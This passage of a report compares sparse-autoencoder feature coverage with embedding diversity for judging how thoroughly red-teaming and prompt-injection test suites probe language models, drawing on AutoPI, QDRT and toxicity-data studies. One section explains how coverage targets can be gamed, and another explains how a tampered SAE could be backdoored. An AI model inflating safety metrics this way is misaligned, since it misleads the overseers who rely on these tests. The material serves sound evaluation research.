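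That is enough to help a tester decide which subjects to examine next, but not to calculate a coverage percentage, because the two testers would be counting different things. A question about the date of a battle fits the Gemma label but not the Llama one, so it could cover the Gemma feature without covering the corresponding Llama feature. The Llama dictionary also has 2.8 times as many features to cover.

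The researchers also repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20 percent of the examples in every benchmark. Coverage scores had a standard deviation of 0.025, which is small compared with the average score of 1 but about 3.6 times the 0.007 cut-off below which a feature counts as missing. The list of missing features may therefore have changed between repetitions. Every repetition used the same SAE, so the test doesn't measure the effect of changing the dictionary.

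In a further check, removing the examples most closely associated with Llama's best features lowered its median score by 0.6 percent, and removing those associated with its worst features raised it by 1.3 percent. This shows that the scores respond to the data as intended, but the formula makes such a result likely with almost any set of features.

A coverage percentage would be more convincing if the tester calculated it with several SAEs of different sizes and seeds and reported the range. If one test suite scored higher than another with every SAE, that ranking would be fairly reliable even if the percentages varied widely.

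### When the coverage score becomes a target

Suppose a developer has to reach 90 percent coverage before releasing a model. The developer could easily do this without finding any faults. For example, with maximum pooling and a threshold of 0, the developer could join hundreds of anchor texts into a few very long prompts. Most of the texts would probably still activate many of their features, so coverage would be high. But the model's answers to these prompts would show almost nothing about how it handles each request separately.

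The developer could also try several dictionaries and report only the highest coverage. If a suite's coverage varies between dictionaries with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, reporting the highest of ten results would add about 4.6 points on average, without any change to the prompts. Dropping the features that are hardest to activate from the target list as "irrelevant" would also raise the figure.

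Coverage can lose its value even if nobody intends to cheat. A generator that keeps texts that activate missing features will tend to select ones that copy a trigger phrase, as with the "Sure, I'd" feature that Li and colleagues targeted. Someone may also have tampered with an SAE before a tester downloads it. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this risk in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*.

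Testers could prevent some of this by choosing the dictionary, target features and counting rules before anyone writes a prompt. They could also measure the finished suite with a second SAE that the prompt writers never used. Prompts that add real variety should raise coverage in both dictionaries, while those that exploit the quirks of one should raise it mainly in that one. Very long prompts would score well with almost any dictionary, so testers would also need to limit prompt length.

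## How does feature coverage compare with the diversity of prompt embeddings?

A tester can also measure the variety of a test suite without using an SAE. A text-embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and texts with similar content usually get similar vectors. Embedding diversity is how spread out those vectors are. Measuring it usually takes less compute than measuring feature coverage and doesn't require access to the tested model's weights, but the tester can't tell from a high score which subjects are missing.

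Nobody appears to have compared feature coverage and embedding diversity by how much harmful behaviour each helps testers find. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on training data and from red-teaming studies that compare embeddings with hand-made attack categories.

### Three embedding measures

Testers usually scale every embedding vector to length 1. The similarity of two prompts is then the product *xᵢ · xⱼ*, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). For a suite of *k* prompts, three common measures are:

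```
mean distance  =  average of (1 − x_i · x_j) over all pairs of prompts
Vendi score    =  exp( −(λ₁·ln λ₁ + λ₂·ln λ₂ + … + λ_k·ln λ_k) )
cluster share  =  clusters that contain at least one prompt / all clusters
```

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the *k* × *k* similarity matrix, divided by *k*. They add up to 1 and show how the suite is spread across independent directions. If all the prompts are identical, one λ is 1 and the rest are 0, so the Vendi score is 1. If all the prompt vectors are orthogonal, every λ is 1/*k* and the score is *k*. The Vendi score is therefore an effective number of different prompts. For the cluster share, the tester first sorts a reference collection of texts into groups with similar vectors.

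Mean distance can hide a lot of repetition. A suite of two orthogonal prompts, each copied 50 times, has a mean distance of 0.505 and a Vendi score of 2. A suite of 100 different prompts in which every pair has a similarity of 0.495 has the same mean distance, but its Vendi score is about 20.

Adding a prompt can lower both the mean distance and the Vendi score. Two orthogonal prompts have a mean distance of 1 and a Vendi score of 2, and adding a copy of either one lowers these to 0.67 and 1.89. Adding prompts can't lower the cluster share or a yes-or-no count of features. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, notes that Vendi scores are comparable only within one experiment, because the highest possible score depends on the number of texts.

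### How the measures can disagree

Suppose suite A asks for the same weapon-making instructions in four forms: a poem, a legal letter, comments in computer code and a message in Swahili. Suite B asks about weapons, fraud, malware and self-harm, each time with the same film-script template. The target features are the four harms. As an invented example, every pair of prompts has a similarity of 0.3 in suite A and 0.8 in suite B, and the tester uses ten clusters:

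| Measure | Suite A: one harm, four forms | Suite B: four harms, one form |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Cluster share | 4/10 = 40% | 1/10 = 10% |
| Safety feature coverage | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |

Both rankings make sense, because suite A is better for checking whether a disguise gets past the model's refusals and suite B is better for checking a range of harms. The embedding measures don't separate variety in disguises from variety in harms. An embedding model that was less sensitive to form and language might put all of suite A in one cluster.

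Embedding diversity also does not specify what a test suite should cover. A suite about bread, football, French grammar and tax forms would probably score higher than both A and B on all three embedding measures, even with no harmful requests in it. Feature coverage has the same problem if the tester counts every feature in the dictionary, but counting only safety features largely avoids it.

### Evidence from training data

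Li and colleagues compared features with clusters in two ways, only one of which is fair. The unfair comparison is a mathematical proof that assigns each relevant SAE feature to the cluster containing the largest share of the anchor texts that activate it. Under the cluster measure, the feature then counts as covered if any generated text falls into that cluster.

Suppose the features for burglary and fraud both belong to a cluster of texts about crime. A generated text about burglary falls in this cluster, so clustering wrongly counts the fraud feature as covered too, although it never activated. The SAE can't be wrong in this comparison, because the proof defines the correct answer by which SAE features activate.

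The proof is valid, but it defines coverage by SAE features, so clusters could only match the SAE or do worse. If clusters defined coverage instead, counting SAE features would produce the errors. For example, the burglary feature might activate on texts in both a cluster of questions and a cluster of news reports. One question would then cover the feature but leave the news cluster empty.

The experiments that Li and colleagues ran avoid this circularity because they judge each method by how well a trained detector recognises toxic messages. The test set is ToxicChat, a collection of 2,853 real user queries of which about 7 percent are toxic. In one experiment, the researchers generated the same number of training texts in three ways and measured the detector's AUPRC:

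| What the generated texts aimed to cover | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline without generated texts) | 39.0% |
| Underrepresented clusters | 45.6% |
| Randomly chosen SAE features | 50.6% |
| Missing SAE features relevant to toxicity | 62.6% |

The method based on missing features beat clusters by 17 points. Random features beat clusters by only 5 points, and choosing features that were relevant and missing added the other 12. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having a list of relevant targets. A fairer comparison would let a language model pick the clusters that concern toxicity, as it did with the features.

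Even the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Targeting missing features scored 62.6 with a detector in which training adjusted small matrices added throughout the model, but 49.1 when Li and colleagues froze the model and trained only its final classifier. They write that their comparisons on this task use the frozen model unless they specify otherwise, and they don't specify the set-up for clusters and random features. If both used the frozen model, targeting missing features would score about 3.5 points higher than clusters and slightly lower than choosing features at random.

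The clusters also come from the internal activations of Llama, the model being trained, so the experiment compares two ways of dividing up one model's activations. An outside text-embedding model might do better or worse. The main comparison comes closer to testing this because it includes SynAlign, another way of generating training data, which Li and colleagues describe as maximising the distances between embeddings. Its detector scored 58.8 (standard deviation 3.8), against 62.6 (standard deviation 4.4) for FAC Synthesis. The gap was clearer with the frozen model, at 42.7 against 49.1.

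### Correlations with word, syntax and embedding measures

Li and colleagues also checked which measures of a dataset's variety go along with better toxicity detection:

| Measure | Correlation with AUPRC |
|---|---|
| FAC | 0.93 |
| Entropy of word pairs (how evenly the dataset uses them) | 0.57 |
| Share of word pairs that are distinct | −0.33 |
| Share of words that are distinct | −0.58 |
| Share of part-of-speech pairs that are distinct | −0.66 |
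| Embedding measures, including mean cosine distance | "weak and inconsistent" |

The figure for FAC is close to the 0.95 in their main results. Datasets with a wider vocabulary and more varied grammar tended to produce worse detectors, perhaps because much of that variety was unrelated to toxicity.

If the comparison uses the same eight synthetic datasets as the main results, most of these correlations are too uncertain to interpret. With eight datasets, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 5 percent level, and only FAC's is. A measured correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results are good evidence that FAC predicted detection well on these datasets, but they don't rule out that embeddings are useful.

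FAC also used more information than the measures it was compared with, because it counts only features relevant to toxicity. The embedding measures describe the spread of the whole dataset, including differences irrelevant to detecting toxicity. An embedding measure would use similar information if it counted how many of the anchor set's toxic clusters each dataset covers.

### Is it better to look inside the tested model?

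Bohacek and colleagues considered using text embeddings for Competency Gaps but decided against them for two reasons. A gap found with an outside embedding model may not correspond to anything the tested model represents. Embedding dimensions also tend to mix many concepts, which makes them harder to interpret than SAE features. The researchers accept that using features ties the results to a particular SAE.

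Their own results weaken the first reason. They found similar broad themes with a different model's SAE, and concluded that the method can still help a model without its own SAE. Li and colleagues likewise found that Llama's features produced better training data for a Qwen model than Qwen's own features did. When a tester is looking for missing subjects, it may not matter much which model the activations come from.

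Feature coverage matters more when the tester wants to know how the tested model processes a prompt. A separate model's embedding of a jailbreak prompt is the same whichever model is being tested, so the tester can't use it to detect that a protective feature has weakened in one model and stayed strong in another.

The second reason is stronger, although testers can interpret clusters too. A tester who finds an empty cluster can read its anchor texts or ask a language model to summarise them. But clustering usually puts each prompt in one group, while a prompt can activate many features. Covering every combination of ten harms and ten attack styles would take 100 clusters, but 20 features could describe each prompt's harm and style separately. If the clusters follow style, the tester may not notice that a harm is missing.

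Embeddings have practical advantages that may outweigh this. A tester needs only the prompts, so the method works for models whose weights aren't public. For example, Damianakis and Psounis measured the embedding distance between successful attacks on Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted model whose activations outsiders can't read.

Measuring the diversity of prompt embeddings also doesn't require training an SAE. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 113 million tokens in about 4.4 hours on four H100 GPUs, or roughly 18 GPU-hours. A research group can manage that and could reuse the SAE for several tasks, but the training adds to the work of running an 8-billion-parameter model and labelling the features. If a suitable SAE already exists, the difference in work between the two methods is much smaller.

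An embedding score also doesn't depend on the tested model, so two companies that use the same embedding model can compare their suites directly, even if their chatbots are unrelated. They can't do this with feature coverage calculated with each company's own SAE, especially since the features an SAE learns can change with the random seed.

### Using one model's SAE to read any text

One compromise is to compute SAE features with a single open model and use them for every suite. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this model the "reader" in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, apply an SAE at layer 50 and keep each feature's maximum activation over the tokens. This gives a vector of 65,536 entries, most of which have a short label.

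These vectors work like embeddings because the reader can process text written by any person or model. They are also easier to control, since a user can keep only the features relevant to a question. For suites A and B, a tester could keep the four features for harms and recalculate the Vendi score. If each prompt activates only the feature for its own harm, suite A scores 1 because its four vectors point the same way, and suite B scores 4 because its four vectors are orthogonal. Keeping the features for language and style instead would probably give suite A the higher score.

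Jiang and colleagues tested their vectors on comparing datasets, finding correlations, grouping texts and retrieving texts with a given property, but not on measuring test coverage. On retrieval, the vectors matched or outperformed the alternatives, which included ordinary embeddings. The SAE method used 3.5 million tokens to describe how one model's answers differed from those of several others, while two methods that relied on a language model alone used 25.3 and 27.5 million. The SAE method also found larger differences on average. A tester could use the same procedure to describe what one red-teaming suite has and another lacks.

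The SAE they used may be a poor choice for safety tests, though. Only 61,521 of its 65,536 features had labels, and the researchers suggest that the rest may lack them because the company Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". The removed features could include ones that a red-teamer wants to cover, so a tester would first need to check the dictionary with known harmful texts.

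Like ordinary embeddings, the method also does not directly examine the tested model. A prompt may activate a weapons feature in the reader model even when the tested model fails to detect that the request is dangerous.

### Do diverse embeddings mean diverse attacks?

Several systems train a language model to write attacks and reward it when the attacks have varied embeddings. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that this need not produce varied attack styles or harms. Two prompts can have distant embeddings because they mention different places and people, yet use the same role-play trick to ask for the same crime. It is also hard to choose the minimum distance at which two prompts count as different, because setting it too high discards good attacks and setting it too low lets in near-copies.

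They defined variety with a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells. Their method, QDRT, trains four attack writers, assigns each a set of styles and rewards prompts that fit a chosen cell and get a harmful answer. The table gives the share of cells for which each method produced at least one prompt:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
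| REINFORCE, which doesn't reward variety | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets, with embedding diversity | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Embedding diversity seems to have helped, since GFlowNets covered 12 to 17 points more of the grid than REINFORCE, though some of that gain may come from other differences between the two training methods. QDRT's lead is partly circular because the researchers trained it to fill the same cells they used to score it. When they had a different language model relabel the attack styles, QDRT still came first on a combined score for harm and variety. This makes it less likely that a biased judge explains the lead, but the circularity remains because the check used the same grid.

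Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an attack writer on example prompts, with instructions naming the risk and style of the target cell. Without any reward, it covered 75, 83 and 82 percent of the grid. Its margin over GFlowNets ranged from slight to clear. This supports giving a generator explicit targets, which feature coverage can also provide, although the targets here came from people instead of an SAE.

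QDRT's attacks covered more cells than GFlowNets' but were apparently no more harmful on average. For Llama, the combined score was 102.2 for QDRT and 80.2 for GFlowNets. Dividing each score by the number of covered cells gives an average harm score of about 0.7 out of 1 for both.

### Taxonomy coverage and embeddings at equal sample size

Damianakis and Psounis compared embedding diversity with coverage of a more detailed list of attack techniques. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other content that an AI agent reads. Their list has 34 techniques in six classes, such as posing as an authority or disguising the instruction in code. Their system, AutoPI, writes an injection for each of 132 narrower techniques, then improves the injections that fail.

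Because AutoPI writes attacks from the same list that measures its coverage, the researchers used embeddings as an outside check. They replaced the goal of each injection and the names in it with placeholders, so that the measure would reflect how an attack works instead of what it asks for. They also compared 98 successful injections from each system, since a larger sample would reach more techniques. The tested agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B:

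| Attack system | Techniques covered | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, without improving failed attacks | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, improving one fixed attack | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |
| The fixed attack itself | 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

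The rankings only partly agree. Excluding the fixed attack, the number of techniques covered has a rank correlation of 0.71 with mean distance and 0.43 with the Vendi score. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only six systems, three of which are versions of AutoPI.

The measures differ because one text can combine several techniques. The fixed attack is a single text that uses five techniques, so it covers all five but has no embedding diversity. AutoDojo's successful attacks resemble one another because five techniques each appear in at least 76 percent of them. The version of AutoPI that starts from one fixed attack covers fewer techniques but varies them more in wording or structure.

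Coverage in a small sample can also rise because each text combines many techniques. On a second benchmark, the researchers compared eight successful attacks per system. PIMiner's attacks covered 16.9 techniques and those from AutoPI's full search covered 8.8, although AutoPI's were farther apart on average (0.61 against 0.57). PIMiner's attacks averaged 5.2 technique labels each, and AutoPI's averaged 1.6. Maximum pooling biases feature coverage in the same way.

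Changing the embedding model changed the order too. The main model had an instruction to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic. With a different model and no instruction, PIMiner had clearly the highest Vendi score, at 13.9, and Climbing the Hill rose to about the same score as AutoPI's full search. AutoDojo scored lowest among the systems that adapt their attacks with both embedding models. Embedding scores are therefore comparable across suites only if they are computed with the same embedding model and instructions.

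Both kinds of variety differ from success rate. With equal compute, Climbing the Hill succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and AutoPI's full search in 43 percent, although AutoPI's successes covered more techniques. A tester who wants to know how easily an agent fails would prefer Climbing the Hill, while one looking for different weaknesses to repair would prefer AutoPI.

### Embeddings, features or both?

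The best evidence that embedding diversity helps find faults comes from image classifiers. In 2023, Aghababaeyan and colleagues used vectors from a pretrained image network to measure the diversity of test images, then compared this diversity with several kinds of neuron coverage. Their best diversity measure was a much better guide than neuron coverage to the number of distinct faults a test set revealed, and it was faster to compute. A measure from inside the tested network is therefore not necessarily better, although SAE features may be more useful than neurons.

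A direct test of feature coverage on language models could also include suites chosen by embedding diversity. Until someone runs that test, testers with access to an SAE have good reason to use both measures. They can use embeddings to remove near-copies from a suite with little compute, then use features to look for subjects that the remaining prompts miss.

| | Embedding diversity | Features of the tested model | Features of a reader model |
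|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts only | The tested model's weights and an SAE | Prompts, an open model and its SAE |
| Cost | Running an embedding model | Small if an SAE exists, otherwise about 18 processor-hours in one case, plus labelling | Running the reader, which had 70 billion parameters in one case |
| Interpretability | Low for distances, better for clusters that someone has summarised | Labelled features, some with wrong labels | Labelled features, some with wrong labels |
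| Comparability | Across tested models, with the same embedding model and, for Vendi scores, suites of equal size | Within one dictionary | Across tested models, with the same reader and SAE |
| Evidence | Better than neuron coverage at indicating faults in image classifiers, mixed results for attack variety | Strong correlation with training-data quality, no direct test on harmful behaviour | Useful for comparing datasets, untested as a coverage measure |
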